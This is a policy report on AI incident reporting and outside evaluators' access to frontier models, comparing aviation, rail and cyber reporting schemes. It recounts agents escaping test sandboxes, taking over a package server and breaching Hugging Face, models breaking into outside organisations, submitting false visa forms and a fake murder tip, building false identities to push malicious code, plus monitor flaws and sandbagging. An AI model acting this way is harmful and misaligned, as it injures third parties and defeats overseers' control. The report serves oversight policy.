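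The Volpe Center, the transport department's research arm, evaluated the pilots using interviews, staff surveys and the railways' own safety records. Halfway through the pilot at the first site, a Union Pacific operation, crews were moving 31% more cars between incidents such as derailments than before, which is about 24% fewer incidents per car. The evaluators also found less use of discipline and better relations between workers and managers.

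The result is encouraging, but it comes from one site that had agreed to take part, and managers willing to join such a scheme may have been improving safety in other ways. The evaluators also belonged to the same department as the regulator that created the scheme.

Despite this benefit, the big freight railways did not stay in the program. When a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, none of the largest freight railways, including Union Pacific, was taking part. The following month, all seven promised to join. A year later, only Norfolk Southern and BNSF had started, each with a small pilot. The dispute was largely over whether railways could still discipline some workers who reported themselves, especially repeat offenders.

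An adviser on AI could take reports from employees too. Someone at a developer usually sees a problem before its executives do, and an engineer could report it without waiting for the company to decide whether to. But the developer would have to promise not to dismiss or sue the engineer, as railways promise not to discipline workers who report problems. Removing the engineer's name would also do little to hide who made the report if the team had only six people.

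### When protection was not enough

CISA, the American cyber defence agency, is a counterexample. In 2016 it opened Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service through which companies and agencies rapidly and automatically exchange technical signs of attacks, such as the address of a hostile server. The 2015 information-sharing law gave participants legal protections, so by the usual argument for advisory bodies, participation should have grown.

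The service had 304 participants in 2020 and 135 in 2022, according to a 2024 report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. The number of indicators they shared fell by 93%, in large part because one major contributor had stopped sharing over security concerns about its own systems. Earlier audits had found that many indicators had too little context to act on.

Legal protection removes a reason to stay silent about an incident, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to report it. Pilots who report incidents to NASA get a waiver of penalties, and a railway worker who reports a dangerous switch may see it repaired. A company that sent CISA a list of hostile addresses received more lists in return.

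By then, Congress had changed its approach to serious attacks. A 2022 law required CISA to write rules making critical infrastructure companies report major incidents within 72 hours. Regulators generally may not use what a company reports to punish it. But if the company doesn't report and CISA has to issue a subpoena, CISA can pass the answers to regulators and prosecutors, who can use them against the company. CISA itself still cannot fine the company for the attack.

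### What counts as an incident during a test

Incidents and near misses are hard to tell apart from ordinary results in AI testing, because testers often try to provoke dangerous behaviour. For example, if testers ask a model to break into a practice computer, its success is a test result, but it causes an incident if it goes on to attack a computer outside the test.

The events at OpenAI in 2026 show how gradually a near miss can turn into a security breach. OpenAI's technical report describes AI agents working in sealed test environments, where the only route to outside software was a package server called Artifactory. On 8 May, an agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, which was a near miss. On 26 May, other agents succeeded. Between 26 June and 4 July, agents had administrator control of Artifactory, which was plainly a security breach,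 though still within OpenAI. A week later, agents were inside another company's systems.

*Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (OECD, 2026), an automatically generated entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, bases its reasoning on the unauthorised access that three organisations suffered during tests of Anthropic's models. That reasoning works well for break-ins but less well for a model that fills in a public web form with false information, because this breaches no one's system and may do no harm if a clerk or a spam filter catches it.

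A better criterion seems to be whether the model acted on a person or system outside the permitted scope of the test, with severity determining how urgent the report is. A blocked attempt to leave the test environment would then be a near miss. The drawback is that this could produce more reports than any adviser could read. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, its first filter flagged 9.2 million. A developer would therefore have to check the flagged cases first and report only the ones it confirmed.

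### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

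OpenAI had received several warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents passing messages through Artifactory and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken over Artifactory. They took the server offline and told its maker about a vulnerability the next day. Cyber testing resumed on 7 July. The managers responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the messages between agents meant.

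Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After another alarm on 19 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They told Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI notified Hugging Face on the day it connected the two events, about 55 days after its own staff had first seen agents reach the internet. A promise of confidentiality would not have prevented most of that delay, because OpenAI had not realized it had anything to disclose. Once it realized this, it could hardly have stayed silent, since Hugging Face's own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's server.

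An outside adviser might still have helped in May or June if somebody at OpenAI had described the messages to it. People who study near misses at many developers are more likely to recognise an early sign than an on-call engineer seeing it for the first time. United's warning could have helped TWA in roughly the same way.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began a review on 23 July, stopped its cyber tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next day. In each, a Claude model was looking for a hidden piece of text in a practice network. The models were told in the prompt that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models broke into three real organisations.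 In one case, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour.

On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular, the security firm that had built the tests, and two of the three affected organisations about the intrusions. Neither organisation had noticed them. Anthropic could not yet reach the third organisation. It told the public on 30 July.

Anthropic's disclosure is stronger evidence of candour than OpenAI's, since it revealed break-ins that outsiders might never have discovered. Anthropic had no confidential channel, and it named itself publicly. But it came forward just after a rival's disclosure had made this kind of failure a national story, when doing so looked responsible and being caught later would have looked much worse. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April.

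The first account was also incomplete. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its search had missed. It also changed its explanation of the events. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures, partly because the models had written in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. By September, after re-running the models with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. An adviser that received only the July report would have learned of three break-ins and been given a misleadingly reassuring explanation for them.

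### Visa forms and a false murder tip

The review that began in July later covered less serious cases. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it first looked for break-ins and then for any unintended contact with real websites. One model could not use a practice version of a government form, so it found the real website and submitted the form there.

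*Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that a Claude model submitted 19 visa applications to the State Department in August and one in May. The department processed none of them. On 18 July, another model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder, but a spam filter caught it. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

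| Event | When it happened | When the developer recognised it | Whom it told, and when | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | Irregular and the organisations, from 27 July | 30 July |
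| A fourth Claude break-in | January | August | The affected parties | September |
| False murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | Philadelphia police, 7 October | 9 October |
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | State Department, 8 October | 9 October |

### Where governments came in

Anthropic contacted the State Department and the Philadelphia police as injured parties, because its models had used their websites. It is much less clear what the companies told the government bodies whose job is to understand such failures.

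In its July statement and two later updates, OpenAI (2026) described working with Hugging Face, the software vendor, the owners of other affected services and outside reviewers. It did not mention reporting the breach to any government, and neither did Anthropic's statement of 30 July. The companies may have told officials privately. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, asked Anthropic whether it had disclosed such events to any government body. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic's reply had not answered that question and that the company had not released the logs he wanted. He had no subpoena, so he could only ask again. By October, Anthropic had said that it had informed the White House and every institution concerned, according to Cumhuriyet's *Anthropic'in yapay zeka modeli sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

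Anthropic offered its most confidential material to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. Under their agreement, METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may tell it confidential information. OpenAI also brought in METR, along with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR cannot punish anyone, so these arrangements give some support to the view that companies share information more readily with bodies that have no enforcement powers. But each company chose its own reviewer, and Anthropic's agreement lasts only eight weeks unless both sides extend it. A public adviser would need access that a company could not end by refusing an extension.

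A public adviser could also compare reports from different companies. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by one outside firm. On 6 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had also reached the internet and exploited an outside service during testing by Irregular, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). An adviser that had learned of an early case could have told every developer to check its outside testers' network settings. But somebody would first have had to notice that case, and Anthropic did not find its January break-in until August.

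### When the assessor has an incident

AISI had an incident of its own that summer. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran 122 cyber tests with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. It recorded 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of the runs, of which 17 involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, created false online identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve the code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm. The tests began four days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach, so the danger of giving such agents internet access was already publicly known.

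AISI reported the incident on 4 August, a week after the last run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company later asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new rules. These include no internet access by default, explicit limits in every prompt, and live monitoring that can end a test. It is reasonable for a developer to set safety conditions for its assessors when its model could do damage in someone else's laboratory, but the conditions also give it grounds to refuse access to an assessor it dislikes.

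No British law specifies whom AISI must report such an event to. AISI belongs to a ministry and has no regulator above it. Like any tester, it should tell the developer and the people affected, but they are not well placed to judge whether it took reasonable precautions. The NCSC has the expertise, but it works closely with AISI and depends on some of the same evidence. A better arrangement would name an outside investigator in advance and require AISI to send a summary to a parliamentary committee within a fixed time. This would be a small burden, and AISI could hardly ask developers to report near misses if it did not report its own.

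### Duties to report AI incidents

According to CNA, a US developer that saw alarming behaviour in a test in September 2026 might have had no clear duty to disclose it. Federal securities rules require public companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states have laws on leaks of personal data, but neither kind of rule would necessarily cover an agent that escaped from a test and harmed nobody.

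California was the first state to require incident reports for the most advanced models, through SB 53, which took effect at the start of 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk, and a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for developers that sign it.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Who can punish | What stays confidential |
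|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Attorney General, up to $1 million per violation | Reports are exempt from public records requests, but the office may share them within government |
| New York's RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Attorney General, up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Protection broadly like California's |
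| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | European Commission, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Trade secrets, though the Commission may use the report for enforcement |
| White House statement of October 2026 | Affected parties and the authorities | Immediately | Not specified | Nothing promised |

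California's arrangement is the closest of these to an advisory model. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports and cannot fine a developer, but it may pass them to other state agencies, and the Attorney General can sue. Developers are not reassured by any limit on how the reports can be used. In Europe, the AI Office is part of the Commission, which can fine developers, so the same institution receives the reports and enforces the rules.

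These duties cover little of what happened in 2026. SB 53 applies to four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require a death or injury, either from stolen model weights or from a loss of control. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face breach fit none of these categories, and the visa forms almost certainly did not.

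The EU Act also defines a serious incident by its harm, which must be death or serious injury to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which could exclude an internal prototype like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

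The deadlines would have made little difference either, because they start when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police nine days after finding the false tip, which would meet a 15-day limit but miss a 72-hour one. By then, the tip had already gone unnoticed for 72 days before Anthropic found it. A legislature that wants earlier reports of this kind would need to require developers to keep test records and search them regularly, which is how Anthropic found almost everything it disclosed in 2026.

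### Bills, and a White House announcement

A bill in Congress would require companies to report dangerous model behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, even if nobody has been harmed. The bill would fill the main gap in the state laws. A separate Senate proposal would let the Commerce Secretary demand evidence that developers are taking reasonable care. Commerce is CAISI's parent department, so developers would want to know whether a report to CAISI could be used as evidence in such an inquiry.

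Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require some organisations to report cyber attacks. In October 2026 the government said it was looking at how the bill could also help identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, according to ITPro. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that the reporting duty might fall only on the victims, meaning operators of essential services, and not on AI companies.

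Reports from victims are useful. Hugging Face detected an intruder and disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. But victims cannot report a near miss inside a developer's laboratory, and two of the organisations that Claude entered did not know that anything had happened. Each report would also go to regulators as well as the NCSC, so the NCSC's promise of confidentiality would not stop regulators from seeing a victim's account.

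The need for a central recipient predates these incidents. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found that the technology ministry lacked an up-to-date picture of AI incidents and that existing regulators would probably miss new harms from frontier models. According to UKAuthority, the think tank recommended starting with the government's own use of AI, then asking regulators and experts where the worst gaps were, and building a team that could investigate, perhaps with a pilot database. Ministers can take the first step without passing a law, because they can order departments to report.

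The White House moved faster. On 9 October, Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the White House's Super Intelligence Force had told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, repair the harm and prevent a repeat. The task force, which includes the director of national intelligence and consumer protection officials, said the process was "not optional". According to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, the administration would not tolerate late reports and expected full cooperation with federal and state law enforcement.

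The statement specified no penalty or enforcement mechanism. A task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing one, although a government that had already pulled Anthropic's Fable model off the market had other ways to punish a developer that ignored the statement. The terms were close to the opposite of NASA's. Companies were to report at once to both the public and those affected, and to cooperate with the police, with no stated protection in return. That may work for incidents that somebody else is likely to discover, but it gives developers very little reason, and engineers even less, to report near misses.

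### A duty to report without punishment

European aviation rules make some reporting compulsory and protect people who report. Under Regulation 376/2014, pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and others must report listed safety events to their organisation within 72 hours. The organisation then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. People can report anything else through a separate voluntary channel.

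In return, member states must not bring proceedings over an unintended breach of the law that they learned about only from a report. Employers may not penalise staff for what they report, and personal details do not go into the national database. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies. The authority can still use a report to correct a danger, such as an unsafe aircraft.

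The regulation allows for a first report that turns out to be wrong. If an organisation finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must send preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days and, normally, final results within three months. Anthropic's change of mind between July and September would have fitted this timetable fairly well.

A similar rule for AI could require developers to report confirmed cases in which a model acted outside a test's permitted scope, including blocked escapes. The adviser would receive reports of near misses, and nobody could use them to punish the company or its staff. Developers would therefore lose less by reporting. Reports of serious harm would also go to a regulator. A state without an AI regulator could start with the near misses, because an adviser can warn other developers without having the power to fine them.

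The hardest cases would be those in which staff had seen the warning signs. European aviation rules protect a pilot who misreads an instrument but not one who knowingly ignores an alarm. At OpenAI, an on-call team looked at the alert of 27 June and let the test continue, and two weeks later agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. If the law treated that decision as an honest misjudgement, the engineers could explain it freely and other developers could learn from it. But if it counted as severe disregard of an obvious risk, the people who knew most about what went wrong would have good reason to get legal advice before saying anything.

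## What privileged access to a model consists of and what it reveals

An adviser with access to the model can look for problems itself, whereas an incident report can contain only what the developer noticed. What the adviser finds depends heavily on the kind of access it has.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) sort access into three levels in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. At the lowest level, an evaluator can only send requests to the model and read its answers. At the middle level, the evaluator also sees some of the model's internal workings, may be able to train it further, and gets fuller documentation. At the highest level, the evaluator sees everything, including the training data and the developer's own test results. These levels are useful for negotiating contracts,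 but each combines kinds of access that evaluators need for different questions.

### The public product and early access

An assessor needs only an ordinary account to find out what a customer could get from the model today with its safeguards working. But with only that account, the assessor cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model's training or from a separate filter, or what the model would have done without either. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it.

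Early access lets an assessor run the same tests before release, though often not on the exact model customers will get. The tests typically use a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during development, and the developer may train it further or change its filters afterwards.

A model can also be in use long before its release. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, according to a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. An assessor who first saw such a model in May would have seen it before its public release, but three months after it could first have posed a danger inside the company. This delay matters because the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype.

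### Reduced safeguards and fine-tuning

Tests with the safeguards off show what the model could do but not how well the safeguards work. A poor result may mean that the model lacks the skill, that the testers gave it bad instructions, or that it deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model a little more on chosen examples. It can help explain a poor result. If a model fails a task but succeeds after training on a few similar ones, it probably had most of the necessary ability already. Fine-tuning also shows whether the model's safety training survives further training, which is important if the developer will let customers fine-tune it. But the assessor is then testing a slightly different model from the one the developer plans to release, and still doesn't know what was in the original training data.

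### The model's reasoning and its weights

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a developer may show customers only a summary. An assessor who can read the full text may learn why a model did something, such as whether it misunderstood an instruction or realised it was being tested. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the independent evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, including this full reasoning. In a June progress report, METR (2026) said deeper access had let it put limits on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

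A model's written reasoning does not always reliably explain its behavior, though, as Anthropic found when it re-ran the models behind the break-ins. An assessor who could read the reasoning but not repeat the test might have accepted the company's first, milder explanation.

A model's *weights* are the numbers that its training produced, and they determine how it responds. An assessor who can examine the weights, and the calculations the model makes with them, can look for signs of behaviour that never appeared in a test. A government with a copy of the weights could also test the model on its own computers without showing the developer the questions. But researchers can interpret only part of what they find in a large model's weights, and the weights don't show how the developer uses the model or who can switch off its safeguards.

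### Documents, logs and staff

Some of the most important questions are about the company rather than the model, such as whether anyone reads the monitoring system's alarms and whether managers followed the company's safety policy when a launch was late. An assessor needs internal documents, logs and conversations with staff to answer them.

METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August 2026. They could read OpenAI's internal code and talk to some of its technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. Tests of the public product would have been very unlikely to find this flaw, because the monitoring system was not part of the product.

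Preparing for an outside review can also reveal problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found its fourth break-in while collecting transcripts METR had requested, before METR had found anything. Anthropic's first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed this break-in.

Even an assessor working on site can miss what nobody wrote down, and may not know which records to ask for. Staff may also say less if a manager is listening. In October 2026 METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with their staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

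### One question, three answers

Suppose a minister asks an advisory body whether a new model could help a novice attack a company's network. The body might recruit 400 novices, divide them into four equal groups, and ask each group to break into a practice network.

| What the group has | Novices who succeed, out of 100 | What the body could tell the minister |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 5 | This is the starting point |
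| The model with safeguards on | 8 | An ordinary user gets little or no help |
| The model with safeguards off | 45 | The model could help a great deal if its safeguards failed |
| The model with safeguards on, plus a way past them that experts found using the developer's documents | 40 | The safeguards work until somebody finds and shares this weakness |

A body that tested only the public product would report an increase of three successes, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. With the safeguards off, the increase is 40. Both results are correct, but a minister who heard only one of them would be badly misled.

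The documents help the body judge how much weight to give each result. They might show that the developer uses several independent protections, or that it relies almost entirely on one filter. Suppose the body thinks there is a 10% chance that a way past the safeguards will become widely known within a year. The expected increase is then 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 35, or about 6 extra successes per 100 novices. If the chance is 50%, the expected increase is 19. The body's estimate of that chance would still be rough, but without the documents it would have much less basis for choosing between 10% and 50%.

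The NCSC would probably care most about the test with safeguards off, because it has to prepare for the safeguards failing or someone stealing the model. The developer would get more from the test that used its documents, because that test identifies what to fix.

### What CAISI and AISI have agreed

By May 2026, CAISI had agreements with five developers: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Some of its 40 or more evaluations covered models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

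These terms are well suited to finding out what a model could do in the hands of a hostile state or a criminal, but less suited to finding out how a developer behaves. NIST's public description of the agreements was mostly about models, and an evaluator who receives a model with its safeguards removed doesn't learn from it who inside the company can use the same version.

AISI's published arrangements go somewhat further on safeguards. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it in-depth access, including tools and details of safeguards that are not public. AISI could therefore attempt the fourth test in the example above as well as the third. CAISI took part in the same work.

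Less public information is available for Google and Microsoft. The AI minister's claim that AISI had pre-deployment access to almost every Western frontier model presumably covers Google's, and perhaps Microsoft's too, but "access" could mean anything from an early account to a version without safeguards. Hurel and colleagues count 30 models that AISI assessed between 2023 and 2025, but this total is little indication of how deeply AISI examined each one.

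European rules are more demanding on paper. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to model versions without safeguards where appropriate. The code does not define "sufficient", so a developer and an evaluator could disagree widely, in good faith, about what it requires.

### What private evaluators get

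By autumn 2026, METR had closer access to developers' internal operations than the published AISI and CAISI terms describe. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said the company wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

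| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first tier, used by the biosecurity group SecureBio | A narrow investigation | The evaluator needs Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic's second tier | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can make redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public |
| Anthropic's third tier, used by METR | Similar to an employee's, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Similar to the second tier |
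| OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood | Internal code, documents and some staff, with an escort and on OpenAI's devices | A broad public summary, with redactions that the evaluators could not independently disclose |

Anthropic's third tier excludes model architecture, which probably rules out giving METR a copy of the weights, because they would reveal much of the architecture. METR can therefore learn a lot about how the company works, but less about the inside of the model than the highest RUSI level would allow.

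The publication terms matter almost as much as the access. OpenAI received a 61-page report from its pilot, while the public received a summary. If a company can remove a finding without disclosing that it did, readers cannot tell whether the evaluators found no problem or the company hid one. Anthropic's second and third tiers avoid the worst of this problem by letting an evaluator object publicly to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Government advisers could ask for similar terms.

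### How much confidence an audit deserves

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how far outsiders can rely on an audit. The AALs measure how confident an evaluator can be in the conclusion, whereas the RUSI levels measure what the evaluator can see. An evaluator with a full copy of the weights might still be unable to say much about whether the company is safe.

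- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly draws conclusions about a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
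- AAL-3 and AAL-4 would let the auditor take progressively less on trust. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect the conclusion. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

AISI's and CAISI's model tests seem to be at about AAL-1. Even technically excellent tests depend on the developer to tell the testers which version they are testing and what will change before release. METR's work inside Anthropic is closer to AAL-2, since its staff can compare what the company says with internal records. But Anthropic still decides what is off limits, and a six-person team can check only a small part of what a frontier developer does.

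AAL-4 is so difficult because no inspection of a single model could rule out deception by the company. If AISI tested a model and found it safe, AISI would still have to confirm that the company later released the same model, had not trained it to recognise AISI's tests, and was not running a more dangerous model elsewhere in the company.

Several of the paper's more than 40 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have some interest in more auditing. The paper also mainly proposes private auditors, partly to avoid depending entirely on governments for expertise. The levels still suit a public adviser, which could use them to tell a minister how much of a finding it had checked for itself.

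### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic completed *Risk Report* (2026), on the risks from its own models, and published a redacted version. One section covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The section makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

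Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for METR. They based their review, which they called "relatively lightweight", solely on the internal version of the section, which included material that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR says that no conclusion changed during Anthropic's checks.

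The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples omitted from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

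That last finding is strong evidence that privileged access is valuable. A careful reader of the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much and could not have discovered the mistake. Readers still have to rely on METR's account, because the examples remain secret.

METR's access made its review better at finding weaknesses than at providing reassurance. A reviewer who sees only the company's own account can show that an argument fails, because an argument that fails on the company's own evidence has a serious problem whatever the other files contain. To confirm that the argument succeeds, the reviewer also needs to know that the company left out nothing important. In May, METR (2026) had likewise found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating research.

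METR's next review was much more thorough. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The October review could not support such a specific disagreement, and a government would want this sort of warning from its own adviser.

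METR also concluded that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Outsiders could not check this, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence to keep it from competitors. OpenAI then published richer data about its own research and found only a small increase on a similar measure. Without the redacted evidence, it is hard to tell whether the two companies differ or one of the analyses is wrong.

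Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, had objected to this kind of secrecy in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgements. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to verify. An accountant's signature is useful partly because outsiders know roughly what the accountant checked, which they don't yet know when an AI assessor signs off.

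This objection seems right about methods but weaker about data. An advisory body could publish how it tests for a danger and how confident it is, without revealing a developer's training secrets or a working recipe for a weapon. It could also say which conclusions depend on evidence that readers cannot see, as METR had the right to do in November. Other experts could then at least criticise the reasoning.

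### What access costs the developer

Developers have good reasons to limit access, and the most obvious is the risk of theft. A frontier model is very expensive to build, and a copy of its weights could let a rival or a foreign government skip most of that cost. The Straits Times reports that companies also fear evaluators could take confidential information to a competitor. Even an honest evaluator who joins a competitor cannot forget what the first company is working on. One METR researcher received a job offer from Anthropic during the 11-week project and declined it. METR's updated rules would now require recusal.

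Models have leaked through outside researchers. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the model's weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Meta permanently lost control of them because it could not recall the copies.

Hurel and colleagues rate the security risks of each kind of access as low, medium or high. A high rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access. Their ratings are only indicative, but some are surprising:

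| Access | Some of the ratings |
|---|---|
| Sending requests and reading answers | High for getting around safeguards, medium for theft of the model |
| Reading the model's internals | High for theft and for accidental exposure |
| Changing the model's internals | High for tampering, removal of safeguards and harmful use, medium for theft |
| Seeing the developer's test results | High for accidental exposure, medium for getting around safeguards |

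Deeper access is generally riskier, but risk doesn't rise evenly with depth. Test results may list a model's known weaknesses, even though reading them requires no access to the model itself. A developer that withholds its weights but emails its test results to an evaluator may be protecting the wrong thing, or at least leaving another valuable thing unprotected.

The framework has limits as a guide for governments. Google supported the project, staff from frontier developers took part in its workshops, and the framework deliberately leaves out access by government regulators. Unlike a small non-profit, a body like AISI can use vetted staff and secure buildings. But foreign intelligence services have more reason to target it, and developers may worry about which other agencies will see what they share.

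Assessors can reduce the risk by examining sensitive material at the developer's premises instead of taking it away. In OpenAI's pilot, the evaluators' devices never left the building. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive information, or having an AI system summarise material too secret to share directly. Each method has drawbacks. A company that supplies the laptop can probably see which files interest the evaluator, and an auditor who reads an AI-written summary has to trust that AI.

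Classified testing creates the opposite problem, because the government has the secrets. An agency may not want to show a developer its test questions about nuclear weapons or its methods for attacking networks. The developer may then be unable to reproduce the result, dispute it or learn much from it. Company staff with security clearances could see more, but they could not freely discuss it with the colleagues who have to fix the flaws.

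The third drawback is the time testing takes. Amodei said that Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months by holding back general release of its Mythos-class models until it had stronger cyber safeguards. That delay was Anthropic's own decision, not an assessor's, but it gives some idea of what a developer loses by waiting. If a developer has a four-month lead, a 30-day test that holds up the release uses a quarter of it. A test that runs while the developer is still doing its own checks may add almost no delay, though engineers still have to prepare the model and answer questions.

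Deep reviews do not fit into a 30-day window. METR's project at Anthropic took 11 weeks, though OpenAI's much smaller pilot took three. An adviser could test each model shortly before release and examine the company's records and monitoring on a separate schedule, so that launches don't have to wait for the slower work. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar mix of periodic reviews of governance and other things that change slowly, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes from day to day.

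## Whether voluntary access lasts

AISI can test an unreleased American model only if the developer is willing and the US government does not block it. Between 2023 and 2026, each condition seems to have failed at least once.

### From Bletchley to Mythos

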